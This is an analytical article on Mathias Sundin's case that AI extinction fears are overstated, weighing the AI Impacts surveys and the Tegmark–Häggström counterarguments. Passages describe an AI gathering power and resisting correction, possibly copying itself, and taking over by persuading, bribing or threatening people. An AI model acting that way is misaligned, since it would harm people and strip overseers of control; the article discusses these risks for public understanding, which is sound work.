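# Mathias Sundin's argument that fears of AI doom are exaggerated

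## Who is Mathias Sundin, and what does he argue?

Mathias Sundin (born 1978) is a Swedish writer, lecturer and former member of parliament. Since 2023 he has argued, in Swedish and in English, that people greatly exaggerate the danger of artificial intelligence wiping out humanity. Researchers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Sundin is not an AI researcher, and much of his argument is about human behavior, such as how journalists report what experts think or what a country gives up when it hesitates. His main Swedish opponents have been Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg.

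### From parliament to Warp News

Sundin was a full-time politician for twelve years. According to *Mathias Sundin (Lib)*, his entry in the register of the Swedish parliament (Sveriges riksdag), he represented the Liberal Party for the county of Östergötland, as a substitute from May to December 2012 and as a full member from September 2014 to September 2018. He sat on the Committee on the Constitution and later on the Committee on Taxation, but he focused on technology. He recalled in *The Fifth Acceleration*, an episode of the AIAW Podcast, that nobody else was interested in the subject, so he had to cover everything from space to AI. The entrepreneurs and scientists he met along the way made him an optimist. He quit politics after noticing how much he complained about people who complain.

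He then started the Warp Institute, a foundation that gathers such people into a community. Around 2020 he started Warp News, a site with a weekly newsletter. He chairs the institute and edits the site, where he writes a column as the "Angry Optimist". He calls his outlook fact-based optimism, by which he means that the record shows the world is improving and that technology is a main cause. He learned it from writers such as Hans Rosling, the Swedish physician who showed audiences how wrong they were about global poverty, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker now pays to support the newsletter.

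Sundin is angry at the news media. He says that angry headlines sell and that journalists learn that their job is to describe problems. Campaigning organisations add to the bad news, because none of them has a reason to announce that its problem has shrunk. Sundin admits to falling for this himself. At one event he told the audience to expect gloom about the world economy from the next speaker, the former finance minister Anders Borg. Borg then said that people only think the economy is doing badly because they read the newspapers. Much of what Sundin writes about AI makes this same complaint.

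### The centaur

Sundin created WALL-Y, a chatbot persona running on a language model, to write for Warp News. It turns press releases and other outlets' articles into short news items. An item that used to take him two hours now takes ten or fifteen minutes, most of it copying and pasting. He also wrote a book with WALL-Y, *The Centaur's Edge*.

Sundin calls a person who works together with an AI a "centaur", a term from Advanced Chess, in which humans and computers play as teams. According to Warp Institute's *Mathias Sundin's AI talk and AI master class*, a page advertising his lecture "Become a centaur", amateurs have beaten grandmasters in these tournaments by being better at using the computers. Sundin concludes that what counts is skill with the tool, which anyone can acquire. He therefore campaigns to get AI quickly to every schoolchild and every employee, as Sweden did with computers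 and broadband in the 1990s.

Chess is a slightly awkward example for Sundin, though. He pointed out on the AIAW Podcast that the chess program in his phone beats the best human players, and it is hard to see what an amateur could add to it. There he argued, unlike in the lecture, that chess is more popular than ever because people are interested in people, and so machines will never replace us. He may well be right about chess, but this is a claim about what people will want to watch, and it leaves open who will make the decisions.

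Still, the centaur explains a lot about his position. When Sundin imagines powerful AI, he imagines a person holding it.

### The AI Commission

In December 2023 the Swedish government appointed Sundin to its AI Commission, a group of about ten people asked to propose ways AI could strengthen the country's competitiveness. Most of the others came from large companies and public authorities, and he was the only one with a background in politics. Häggström (2024), in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, called the appointment a small sign of governmental dysfunction.

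The commission met about 150 organisations, and Sundin got the impression that all of them were waiting for something, often the commission's own report. The members therefore delivered the report, with its 75 proposals, in November 2024, after little more than half of their eighteen months. The proposal he worked on most, "AI for all", would have let Swedes use the paid versions of several AI tools for free for six or twelve months. He modelled it on a late-1990s reform that subsidised home computers.

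### The pause letter and the argument behind it

Sundin's writing on existential risk is largely a response to one document. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tegmark leads, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tegmark initiated the letter, as Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) note in *Setting the AI Agenda*, a study of the Swedish debate. By August, 33,002 people had signed it, including Elon Musk. The idea, the columnist Konrad Olsson (2023) explained in *Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate*, was that a joint pause would let developers assess their effect on society without fear of a competitor getting ahead, and that six months was too short for anyone to need to worry about China. He recalled that the media mostly met the letter with ridicule or a friendly shrug.

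The letter rests on an argument older than ChatGPT. It starts from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people in nearly every field. Such a system would not necessarily share human goals, because an AI can be good at reaching goals without having good ones. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with an AI instructed to make as many paper clips as possible. It doesn't hate anyone, but it keeps turning resources into paper clips, with no regard for human life, until nobody is left.

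Almost any goal is easier for an AI system to reach if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reasons to gather power and resist correction, even if it were neither conscious nor malicious. If it could outplan its makers, they might not get a second chance to give it the right goal.

People can accept the argument without concluding that disaster is certain, or even that nobody should ever build superintelligence. In a talk on Swedish public radio in August 2023, which Häggström quotes at length in translation, Tegmark also described a good outcome, in which humans control a superintelligence that is neither misaligned nor in competition with us, and nobody uses it maliciously. He thought it would quickly find cures for all diseases. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he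 said that now is the perfect time for safeguards because superintelligence does not exist yet.

### Four claims

Sundin's argument that fears of AI doom are exaggerated consists of four claims, which are worth considering separately because each could be true while the others are false.

Sundin says that expert opinion is misreported. Campaigners and journalists often cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers as proof that the field fears a catastrophe, and he thinks they make far too much of it. If he is right, one popular reason for worry no longer holds. The paper-clip argument is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how many researchers are worried.

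Sundin says that nobody knows how to build the system people fear, so confident predictions of how it would behave are speculation. The subtitle of his 2024 Quillette article, *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, makes the more general point that a disaster people can imagine need not happen. This is logically sound, and Tegmark would probably agree. They disagree about who has to prove what before anyone builds such a system.

  

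The disagreement is over who has to prove what before anyone builds the thing.

Sundin calls the alarm a technology panic, a wave of public fear about a new technology that later proves out of proportion. He answered the pause letter with a counter-letter in the same spirit. He reasons that earlier alarms came to little and this one looks like them, so it will probably come to little too. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the current alarm resembles the earlier ones.

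Sundin also says that alarm about AI deprives humanity of benefits, because frightened people and governments put off using a technology that could help them. On the AIAW Podcast, he cited a new survey from the Swedish Internet Foundation in which 39% of Swedes had used generative AI during the past year. He recalled the Danish figure as about 48%. Sundin said Tegmark's radio talk can't have helped, and he is still angry about it.

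The numbers are weak evidence at best. Sundin also offered another explanation, that Sweden had grown "fat and happy" after its success with computers and the internet, and he presented no evidence that would distinguish between the two. There is also some reason to doubt that talk of extinction dominated what Swedes were reading. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. From 2022 onwards, the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks, meaning concrete harms that could soon follow from the use of AI. But the study leaves out radio, where Tegmark had his largest audience.

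Sundin and Tegmark hardly differ on how much good AI could do. Both expect it to help cure cancer, and both would see it as a loss if that never happened. They disagree about whether developing AI too quickly or too slowly is the greater threat to those benefits.

### What he concedes, and where he leaves Andreessen

Sundin accepts that AI can do harm. He grants that criminals use it for fraud, and that it will take over some jobs, which will sometimes hurt people. He also accepts the need for shared safety protocols. This is a bigger concession than it may seem, because the signatories of the pause letter wanted the laboratories to spend the six months writing exactly such protocols, though Sundin rejects the pause itself.

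In June 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. According to Olsson's summary, it argues that the doomsday scenarios have no basis in engineering or science, that today's systems are little more than autocorrect on steroids, and that every child and adult stands to gain an infinitely patient tutor or assistant. Sundin praised the essay but made one objection, that AI will not "save the world".

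He returned to the theme in 2025, telling the AIAW Podcast that AI can help solve problems like cancer, but not hunger. The world already has enough food and the means to move it, he argued, and people starve mostly because they live under rulers who do not care whether they eat. He added that dictators are also good at using technology.

The autocorrect part of Andreessen's case soon became outdated. In the same episode, the hosts discussed Claude Sonnet 4.5, a new model from Anthropic that could reportedly keep working on a task for thirty hours.

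### His latest known position

Judging by the news it mentions, that interview dates from around the start of October 2025. It is also Sundin's latest known statement on AI risk, as a non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found nothing newer. His position had barely changed. When asked whether the future would look more like *The Terminator* or utopia, he said it would be well on the utopian side but not fully utopian.

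He was then about to publish another book, also called *The Fifth Acceleration*. In it, he argues that human progress has sped up abruptly a few times, each time because ideas began to spread better. The first acceleration came with the first idea, the second with language, the third with farming and writing, and the fourth with the science, democracy and industry of the last few centuries. He argues that the fifth is happening now, because machines have learned to understand human language and billions of people can use them without knowing how to program.

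Sundin is sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come, since nothing in the laws of physics forbids it, but he says it won't come within ten years. That forecast depends on his unusual definition of AGI. Most people in the field use the term for an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Sundin follows the physicist David Deutsch and means an AI with a mind and opinions of its own, which does what you ask only if it wants to. His forecast is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a dangerous AI need not meet his definition. Bostrom's paper-clip machine has no opinions and is dangerous because it does exactly what somebody told it to do. A system like that could arrive long before anything Sundin would call AGI.

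In the interview, Sundin has no patience with people who say that language models are about to hit a wall. He says humans will go through it, past it or under it. It is hard to hold that view and also take much comfort from the fact that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence. He could reply that the same ingenuity will solve the safety problems, and he presumably would, since he believes that everything physically possible is solvable. His disagreement with Tegmark would then be about whether people solve the safety problems before they work out how to build a superintelligence.

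Sundin does worry about concentrated power, which he called "the worst thing in the world" when one of the hosts objected that AI was enriching a handful of companies. He said that nobody, however decent, should have as much power as Mark Zuckerberg. He still expects AI to spread power more widely overall, because ordinary people will have strong language models of their own. His remedy is for as many people as possible to start using the tools.

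Sundin even expects people to merge with AI eventually, perhaps by connecting their brains to it, and thinks this will feel undramatic, much as carrying a phone everywhere does. Tegmark, who discussed the same prospect that month in his interview with The World, does not like the idea of somebody in San Francisco deciding it for his two-year-old son.

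## How many AI researchers expect a catastrophe?

In the spring of 2023, the statistic that people worried about AI cited most was that half of all AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who now campaigns for more careful technology, cited it alongside a comparison to boarding an unsafe aircraft. Tegmark cited it in *Time*. GU Journal's *AI* reported that year that his article had a considerable impact, but critics objected that the survey behind the number was too small and unscientific.

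AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed the machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2022. Its results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), lists ten pieces that cited the survey, five of them from The New York Times.

Sundin answered with a fact-check. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), an entry on the link-sharing site Upcarta, carries its headline and gives the date as 9 May 2023. Sundin called the statistic a factoid, meaning something invented or assumed that people pass off as fact. He overstated the claim a little himself, summarizing it as half of AI researchers believing that AI will kill us, which is much stronger than a 10% chance. His main argument, though, is about how many people had given that answer.

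### From 4,271 researchers to 81

AI Impacts randomly selected half of the authors who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It emailed about 4,271 people, and 738 of them answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17%.

Harris and Tegmark were quoting a single question from the survey. AI Impacts had asked how likely it is that humans will fail to control future advanced AI, and that this will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Only 162 people answered, and the "half of all AI researchers" were the 81 of them who put the probability at 10% or higher.

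The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed to the same 81 people. Nirit Weiss-Blatt quotes her in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and adds that some of the 81 were students. In Sweden, the science journalist Maria Gunther also criticised the claim.

AI Impacts had also asked other people a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI without any mention of lost control. The median of the 149 answers was 5%, meaning that at least half of the people said 5% or more. It is odd that the narrower question had a higher median, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that a specific story feels more likely than a general one. Sundin had reason to complain, because Harris and Tegmark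 quoted the question with the higher median.

But 81 is also misleadingly small. AI Impacts had a third question, meant for all respondents, about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 559 answers for "extremely bad" had a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. A quarter of the respondents said zero, while 48%, or roughly 270 people, said 10% or more. Harris could have cited the 48% and hardly changed his sentence, although an extremely bad outcome doesn't have to be extinction.

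### Why only 162 people answered

Most of the 4,271 researchers invited to take the survey did not respond. Most of the 738 who did never saw the question about extinction that Harris quoted, though Sundin's figures could easily suggest that they skipped it. AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, as it had already explained in August 2022 in its blog post *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*.

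Katja Grace, who leads the survey, returned to this misunderstanding in a long reply to critics. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) reports that in the next round, in 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

Dividing 162 by 4,271 gives just under 4%, which sounds damning. But that 4% is the product of two quite different numbers:

162/4,271 = 738/4,271 × 162/738 ≈ 17% × 22% ≈ 4%

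The 17% may be a source of bias, because people chose whether to take part, and those who did may hold different views from those who didn't. The 22% is mostly due to random selection, which doesn't depend on anyone's views about AI, so it makes the result less precise without biasing it in either direction.

Only 536 of the 738 respondents to the 2022 survey, or 73%, finished it. Grace defends the survey in her FAQ by citing the 2023 completion rate of 95%, which doesn't really cover the round that Sundin attacked. About 180 respondents gave no usable answer to the question about good and bad outcomes, even though it was meant for everyone. In the worst case, where all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the share putting it at 10% or more would fall from 48% to 36%, which isn't a negligible correction.

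### Tegmark's margin of error

Tegmark replied to Sundin that the margin of error was only 4%. He was right that 162 answers can be enough, but his margin was half as wide as the one pollsters normally use.

If AI Impacts repeatedly drew 162 researchers at random, the share who say 10% or more would vary a little from one draw to the next. The usual size of that variation is called the standard error. For a share close to one half, it is 50/√162, or about 3.9 percentage points, which is Tegmark's 4%. But a range of one standard error on either side captures the true value only about two times in three. Pollsters usually want a range that captures it 95% of the time, which has to be about twice as wide. That gives 50%, plus or minus 8 points, or about 42% to 58%.

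Even 42% would be close enough to "half" for a newspaper. In his answer to Tegmark, Sundin rightly conceded that his headline could have been more nuanced. He had shown that the claim went further than the evidence, but to deny it outright he needed evidence that fewer than half of AI researchers see such a risk, and he had none.

However, the margin of error only accounts for chance in who was sampled. It would cover all of the uncertainty if AI Impacts had picked 162 researchers at random and all of them had answered.

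### The 2023 round

AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at any of six venues, up from two, and offered each $50. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers both rounds and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. Some 2023 respondents got a new version of the extinction question, limited to the next 100 years.

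| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 answers, median 5%; 48% said 10% or more | 2,704 answers, median 5%; 38% said 10% or more |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 answers, median 5% | 1,321 answers, median 5%; 47% said 10% or more |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 162 answers, median 10%; 50% said 10% or more | 661 answers, median 10%; 51% said 10% or more |
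| The same, within 100 years | – | 655 answers, median 5%; 41% said 10% or more |

The question that Sundin attacked got almost exactly the same result with four times as many answers, so the original result was not due to the small number of answers.

The other change helps Sundin's argument more. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers may have become less worried, or unworried people may have dropped out of the 2022 survey but finished the 2023 one, when far fewer respondents quit. The 38% is close to the worst case of 36% for 2022, though that may be a coincidence.

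Sundin could have found more support in other answers from the 2023 survey than in the number of researchers who expect a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Faster progress would make 39% most optimistic about the future, while 35% chose slower progress. But 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

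### The people who never answered

A larger sample does not correct for people who ignore the invitation. In 2022, 83% of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not respond, and nobody knows what they think. The true share of invited researchers who saw at least a 10% risk of losing control in this way would be 9% if none of the nonrespondents did, and 91% if all of them did. Both figures are absurd, but the survey alone cannot rule them out. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to see that much risk, the true share would be 29%.

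Self-selection can strongly affect answers to this sort of question. Organisers of a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The audience's average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording, answer format and date also differed, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap.

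Grace thinks a large bias of this kind is unlikely in her survey. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. In 2022 she also tried different logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and saw no clear effect on how many people responded. She says this was not a careful experiment.

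Her best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked people how much thought they had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said "a great deal". Those who said "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Someone who has barely thought about the question seems unlikely to take a survey in order to spread alarm about it.

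This is a good argument that activists didn't produce the 5% median. It gives less support to the claim that half of researchers see a risk of 10% or more, because a median of 5% is compatible with many different shares above 10%. Grace and colleagues give such shares for the question about extremely bad outcomes: 34% of those who had thought little about the subject went above 10%, and 71% of those who had thought a lot. But they also report a median of 5% for the people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Checking respondents also can't show that they resemble the researchers who didn't respond, since someone who accepts the invitation may differ from someone who deletes it even if both have thought equally little about AI risk.

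Some people did skip the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many were written from a doomer's perspective. Critics of the survey have missing respondents like him in mind. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, by contrast, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply when strangers email her asking for more work.

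The effect depends on how many non-respondents are like Dietterich. Grace mentions 10% as a possible figure, based on a poll that only twelve people answered, but she doubts that it is so high. If 10% of non-respondents are like him, all of them would have put the risk below 10%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the 50% from 2022 would become 46%. For it to fall to 20%, only about one in seven non-respondents could put the risk at 10% or more, compared with half of respondents. That seems unlikely, but nobody has managed to ask the non-respondents.

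### What people mean by 10%

Most retellings of the survey use "extinction" as shorthand, but the questions also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and she suspects it may be a small part. This matters more for a headline about AI killing everyone than for existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of control.

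It is also unclear how seriously to take the numbers. In an earlier study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group of college graduates first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who got the ordinary question. Grace doubts that AI researchers are so easy to sway. She points out that someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5.

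Dietterich's deeper complaint is that most respondents haven't done any careful risk analysis. Grace doesn't really claim they have, and she warns against treating the forecasts as reliable. She thinks they are useful because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey shows that this is false, even if every number in it is a poor forecast.

### Other polls

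The AI Impacts results are at the high end, but other surveys, several of which Grace and colleagues review, asked different questions. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers from the same two conferences a similar question about good and bad outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That survey's response rate was about 5%, well below the one Sundin objected to. When Karger and colleagues asked about literal extinction from AI by 2100, the AI experts gave a median of 3%, and forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%.

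For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, with a response rate of 10%. He found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is a sensible position and fairly close to Sundin's. Field also found that 63% knew nothing about "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the power-seeking part of the argument behind the pause letter, or had only heard the name. The least worried people tended to know the least about such ideas. This could be because learning the argument makes people worry, or because worried people seek it out.

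A much lower number, 3%, has also been going around. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, attributes it to a University College London survey that let researchers describe their worries in their own words. The source is weak, but the result is plausible and doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings. A researcher may well give a disaster a 10% chance when asked about it directly, but still name misinformation first when asked an open-ended question about their worries.

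AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but Grace was still promising the results in October 2025, and the organization's blog listed none in January 2026. Public debate has meanwhile returned to individual estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These estimates show that well-informed people hold such views, but not how common the views are.

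### What is left of Sundin's objection

Sundin was right that nobody should say "half of all AI researchers", because only about one in six of the people AI Impacts contacted responded. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. Harris and Tegmark had based their claim on the wording that gives the highest share. Anyone who cites the survey should mention the response rate and say "extinction or permanent disempowerment" if that is what the question was about.

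Sundin's point about the 81 people has not held up. The count was low mainly because of how AI Impacts distributed its questions, and the larger survey had the same result.

The median answer to the broader extinction question, the more cautious figure, was 5% in both rounds, which isn't very comforting either. To show that this is far too high, Sundin has to argue that the researchers are wrong about AI, not just recount their answers.

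## Does it matter that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence?

Sundin's fact-check of the survey, which Upcarta reproduces, also disputes a comparison Harris drew from it. Harris had asked whether you would board an aircraft if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% risk of a crash. Sundin answers that the aircraft doesn't exist. He argues that the fear of extinction assumes somebody succeeds in creating a superintelligence, but nobody knows how to do that, or even how to reach AGI, the step before it. He likens asking AI researchers about the danger to asking the Wright brothers, at the time of their first flight, about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. In 1903 people could imagine such a machine, he writes, but they had no idea how to build one.

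This argument works well against Harris. An engineer can estimate the risk of a plane crash from drawings, test flights and records of earlier accidents. An AI researcher who puts the risk from superintelligence at 10% has no comparable evidence, so the number is closer to a hunch than to a failure rate.

But the Wright brothers did know something about the dangers of flying. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pilot whose work they had studied, died after a crash in 1896. They couldn't have estimated how often jumbo jets would crash, but they knew enough about gravity to say, without seeing drawings of one, that if it fell out of the sky, most of the people on board would die.

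The argument behind the pause letter relies on general claims about what a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to do. Those claims may be false, but the fact that nobody knows how to build such a system doesn't make them false.

### A disaster that somebody imagined

Sundin argues in Quillette that imagining a disaster doesn't make it happen. The history of the atomic bomb offers a good example, which comes from his opponent, Häggström. In *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023*, the afterword to a new edition of his book on AI, Häggström (2023) describes a worry within the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air and kill all life on land. Three physicists investigated and found this extremely unlikely, but they wanted further study because their argument was complex and lacked experimental support. The project set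 off the first bomb on 16 July 1945 anyway. The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it couldn't have.

This case strongly supports Sundin's argument, because serious experts had considered a terrible disaster that was in fact impossible. But the physics of nitrogen made it impossible, and the three physicists had equations they could use to check. Nobody can do the corresponding calculation for a superintelligence. Häggström objects that the people in charge went ahead before they knew the disaster was impossible.

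He sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the language model the company released in March 2023. OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not capable of copying itself and acquiring resources on its own, and that fully characterising the risks required more research. Häggström half suspects that an employee planted the call for more research as a discreet warning. This seems far-fetched, as researchers often end reports that way. The word "probably" supports his point better, because it shows that OpenAI was not certain.

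### What follows from not knowing

It helps to split the risk in two:

P(disaster) = P(somebody builds a superintelligence) × P(disaster, if somebody builds it)

If, for illustration, the first probability is 50% for this century and the second is 10%, the risk is 5%. Someone who wants to lower the risk to one in a thousand without changing the first probability must put the second at one in 500. That is a very confident claim about how a machine nobody has designed would behave, and Sundin himself argues that nobody is in a position to make confident claims about such a machine.

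Sundin is sure that even AGI in his demanding sense will come one day, so he can't lower the first number instead. For him, the fact that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence can only mean that the danger is far off.

The argument also doesn't fit the survey question about good and bad long-run outcomes, where respondents had to assume that very capable machines would exist. Sundin used the answers to that question to show that the researchers saw greater possibilities than dangers, but if the Wright brothers can't judge how dangerous a jumbo jet will be, they can't judge its comfort either. He wrote a mock headline about a 50% chance of paradise, though he added that nobody should draw conclusions like that from such a weak survey.

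None of this makes 10% the right number. Someone who is nearly certain of disaster claims at least as much knowledge as someone who is nearly certain of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of research on controlling advanced AI, is about as pessimistic as anyone in the debate. According to Häggström, even he thinks people would probably solve the problem if they had a century and could learn by trial and error, as scientists usually do. Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he thinks they don't have that long and can't rely on trial and error, since the first failure with a superintelligence could be the last. Both premises need evidence too.

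### 1903 or 1925

In *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Pogue's 2015 interview for Scientific American, Tegmark chose a different year for his comparison, saying that AI was where nuclear weapons were in 1925, when it would have been hard to explain the danger of something that was only an idea. He said the things people worry about don't exist, but might in 20, 50 or 100 years. So Tegmark had accepted Sundin's premise eight years before Sundin used it against him, but he concluded that people should think about the problem now.

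In 1925, the year Tegmark chose for his comparison, nobody had a blueprint for an atomic bomb. James Chadwick had not yet discovered the neutron, and chemists in Berlin did not split uranium until 1938. The first bomb was built in 1945, 20 years after Tegmark's date. The jumbo jet came 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Neither comparison is evidence about AI, because both men picked inventions they already knew had worked, and many other machines that people imagined were never built. The comparisons do show that the lack of a blueprint is a poor measure of how much time is left.

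People can also reason about a machine before anyone can build it. Alan Turing did so in 1951, in a passage that Häggström (2023) quotes on a lecture slide in *AI risk as a global environmental problem*. Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences. He thought they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He may have been wrong, but a critic would have to say where his reasoning fails.

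Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute wrote *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) to work out what he thought of the risk. He accepts that people may be right when they say that superintelligence is decades away, or that language models will never get there, but argues that this doesn't change the fundamental concerns if somebody eventually builds it by some route.

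That seems half right, because the distance affects what people should do about a superintelligence but not whether it would be dangerous. If superintelligence is fifty years away, researchers can learn from a long series of weaker systems, and a six-month pause in 2023 would have achieved little. If it is five years away, six months is a tenth of the time available. Sundin's observation is therefore relevant to the pause letter if "nobody knows how" means "not for a long time".

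### Building without a blueprint

It may not matter that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, because developers don't build AI models the way engineers build aircraft. Häggström's afterword describes how OpenAI made its models. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion the year after, and observers thought GPT-4 had about ten times as many as GPT-3. The company fed each model enormous amounts of text, adjusted the parameters to make it better at predicting the next word, and then tested it to see what it could do. Nobody had planned how it would write verse or pass a bar exam. Even the developers know little about how such a model produces its answers.

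Nobody could build a jumbo jet this way. If the method can produce superintelligence, developers may build it without ever understanding it, and the ignorance that Sundin finds reassuring would be a large part of the danger. It is an open question whether the method can do this, and Häggström treats it as one. In September 2023 he wrote that the decisive breakthrough might come before 2030, but that it was still entirely reasonable to expect it in the 2030s, the 2040s or later.

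He gave some weight to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who tries to estimate when AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2020 she published a median date of 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040. A forecast that shifts by a decade in two years isn't very solid, but the move to an earlier date counts against Sundin's argument.

Sundin also made a much bolder claim the month after GPT-4 was released. In a reply to Häggström in the newspaper Aftonbladet, he wrote that the model can't think and is not intelligent, "not even a little". Häggström answers with a riddle that Google's language model PaLM solved in 2022. Michael is standing in a world-famous French museum in front of its best-known painting, but the artist only reminds him of his favourite childhood cartoon character. Which country does the object in the character's hand come from? PaLM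 went from the Louvre to the *Mona Lisa*, from Leonardo da Vinci to the Ninja Turtle of the same name, and from his sword, a katana, to Japan. It made one small mistake, giving the turtle the surname da Vinci. Häggström argues that everyone would call it thinking if a person had reasoned like this.

One riddle is weak evidence of how intelligent a model is, since researchers like to show off their best examples. Sceptics collect failures. The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas filled some fifty pages with GPT-4's blunders, such as failing to work out whether a woman who died at 11 p.m. was alive at noon. But people say stupid things too, and a model that blunders often can still have some intelligence. A few good counterexamples are enough to refute a claim as strong as "not even a little".

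Of Sundin's premises from 2023, this one has held up worst. He seems to have dropped it himself, since his "fifth acceleration" depends on machines that understand language. Häggström wrote in 2023 that AI still managed only fairly small programming tasks. Two years later, Sundin's hosts on the AIAW Podcast were talking about thirty-hour ones. In his Lund lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), Häggström (2025) cited two limited studies in *Nature* suggesting that AI may be able to beat doctors at diagnosis.

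The idea of AGI as the step before superintelligence has also become less useful. Häggström relied on the concept in 2021, but by 2023 he thought it led people astray. An AI counts as AGI only if it matches humans at everything, so any silly mistake looks like proof that the danger is remote. His favourite example is an AI-controlled television camera that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but followed the linesman's bald head instead. That skill hardly matters for taking power, and an AI could lack it while becoming dangerously good at persuading people and developing better AI, which matter a great deal.

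If the aircraft in Sundin's analogy stands for a superintelligence, he is still right that it doesn't exist. "No one had any idea how" is harder to defend, because developers have at least a method that keeps producing more capable systems, even if nobody knows how capable those systems can become.

### Would it do anything?

In an interview with Sundin, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that intelligence alone cannot overcome eight billion people's will to survive. Sundin does not necessarily share this view, but it fits his habit of describing AI as a tool that somebody uses.

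Kelly is right that a mind in a data center needs electricity, repairs and somebody to carry out its plans, and that people control all of these. But eight billion people rarely act together, and their will to survive only helps if they notice that their survival is at stake. Häggström thinks an AI with a great command of language could use persuasion, bribes or threats to get people to do things for it, rather than rely on an army of robots. The takeover could be slow and even voluntary, as an increasingly passive population hands over one decision after another. The physicist Hannes Alfvén told such a story in a Swedish novel as early as 1966.

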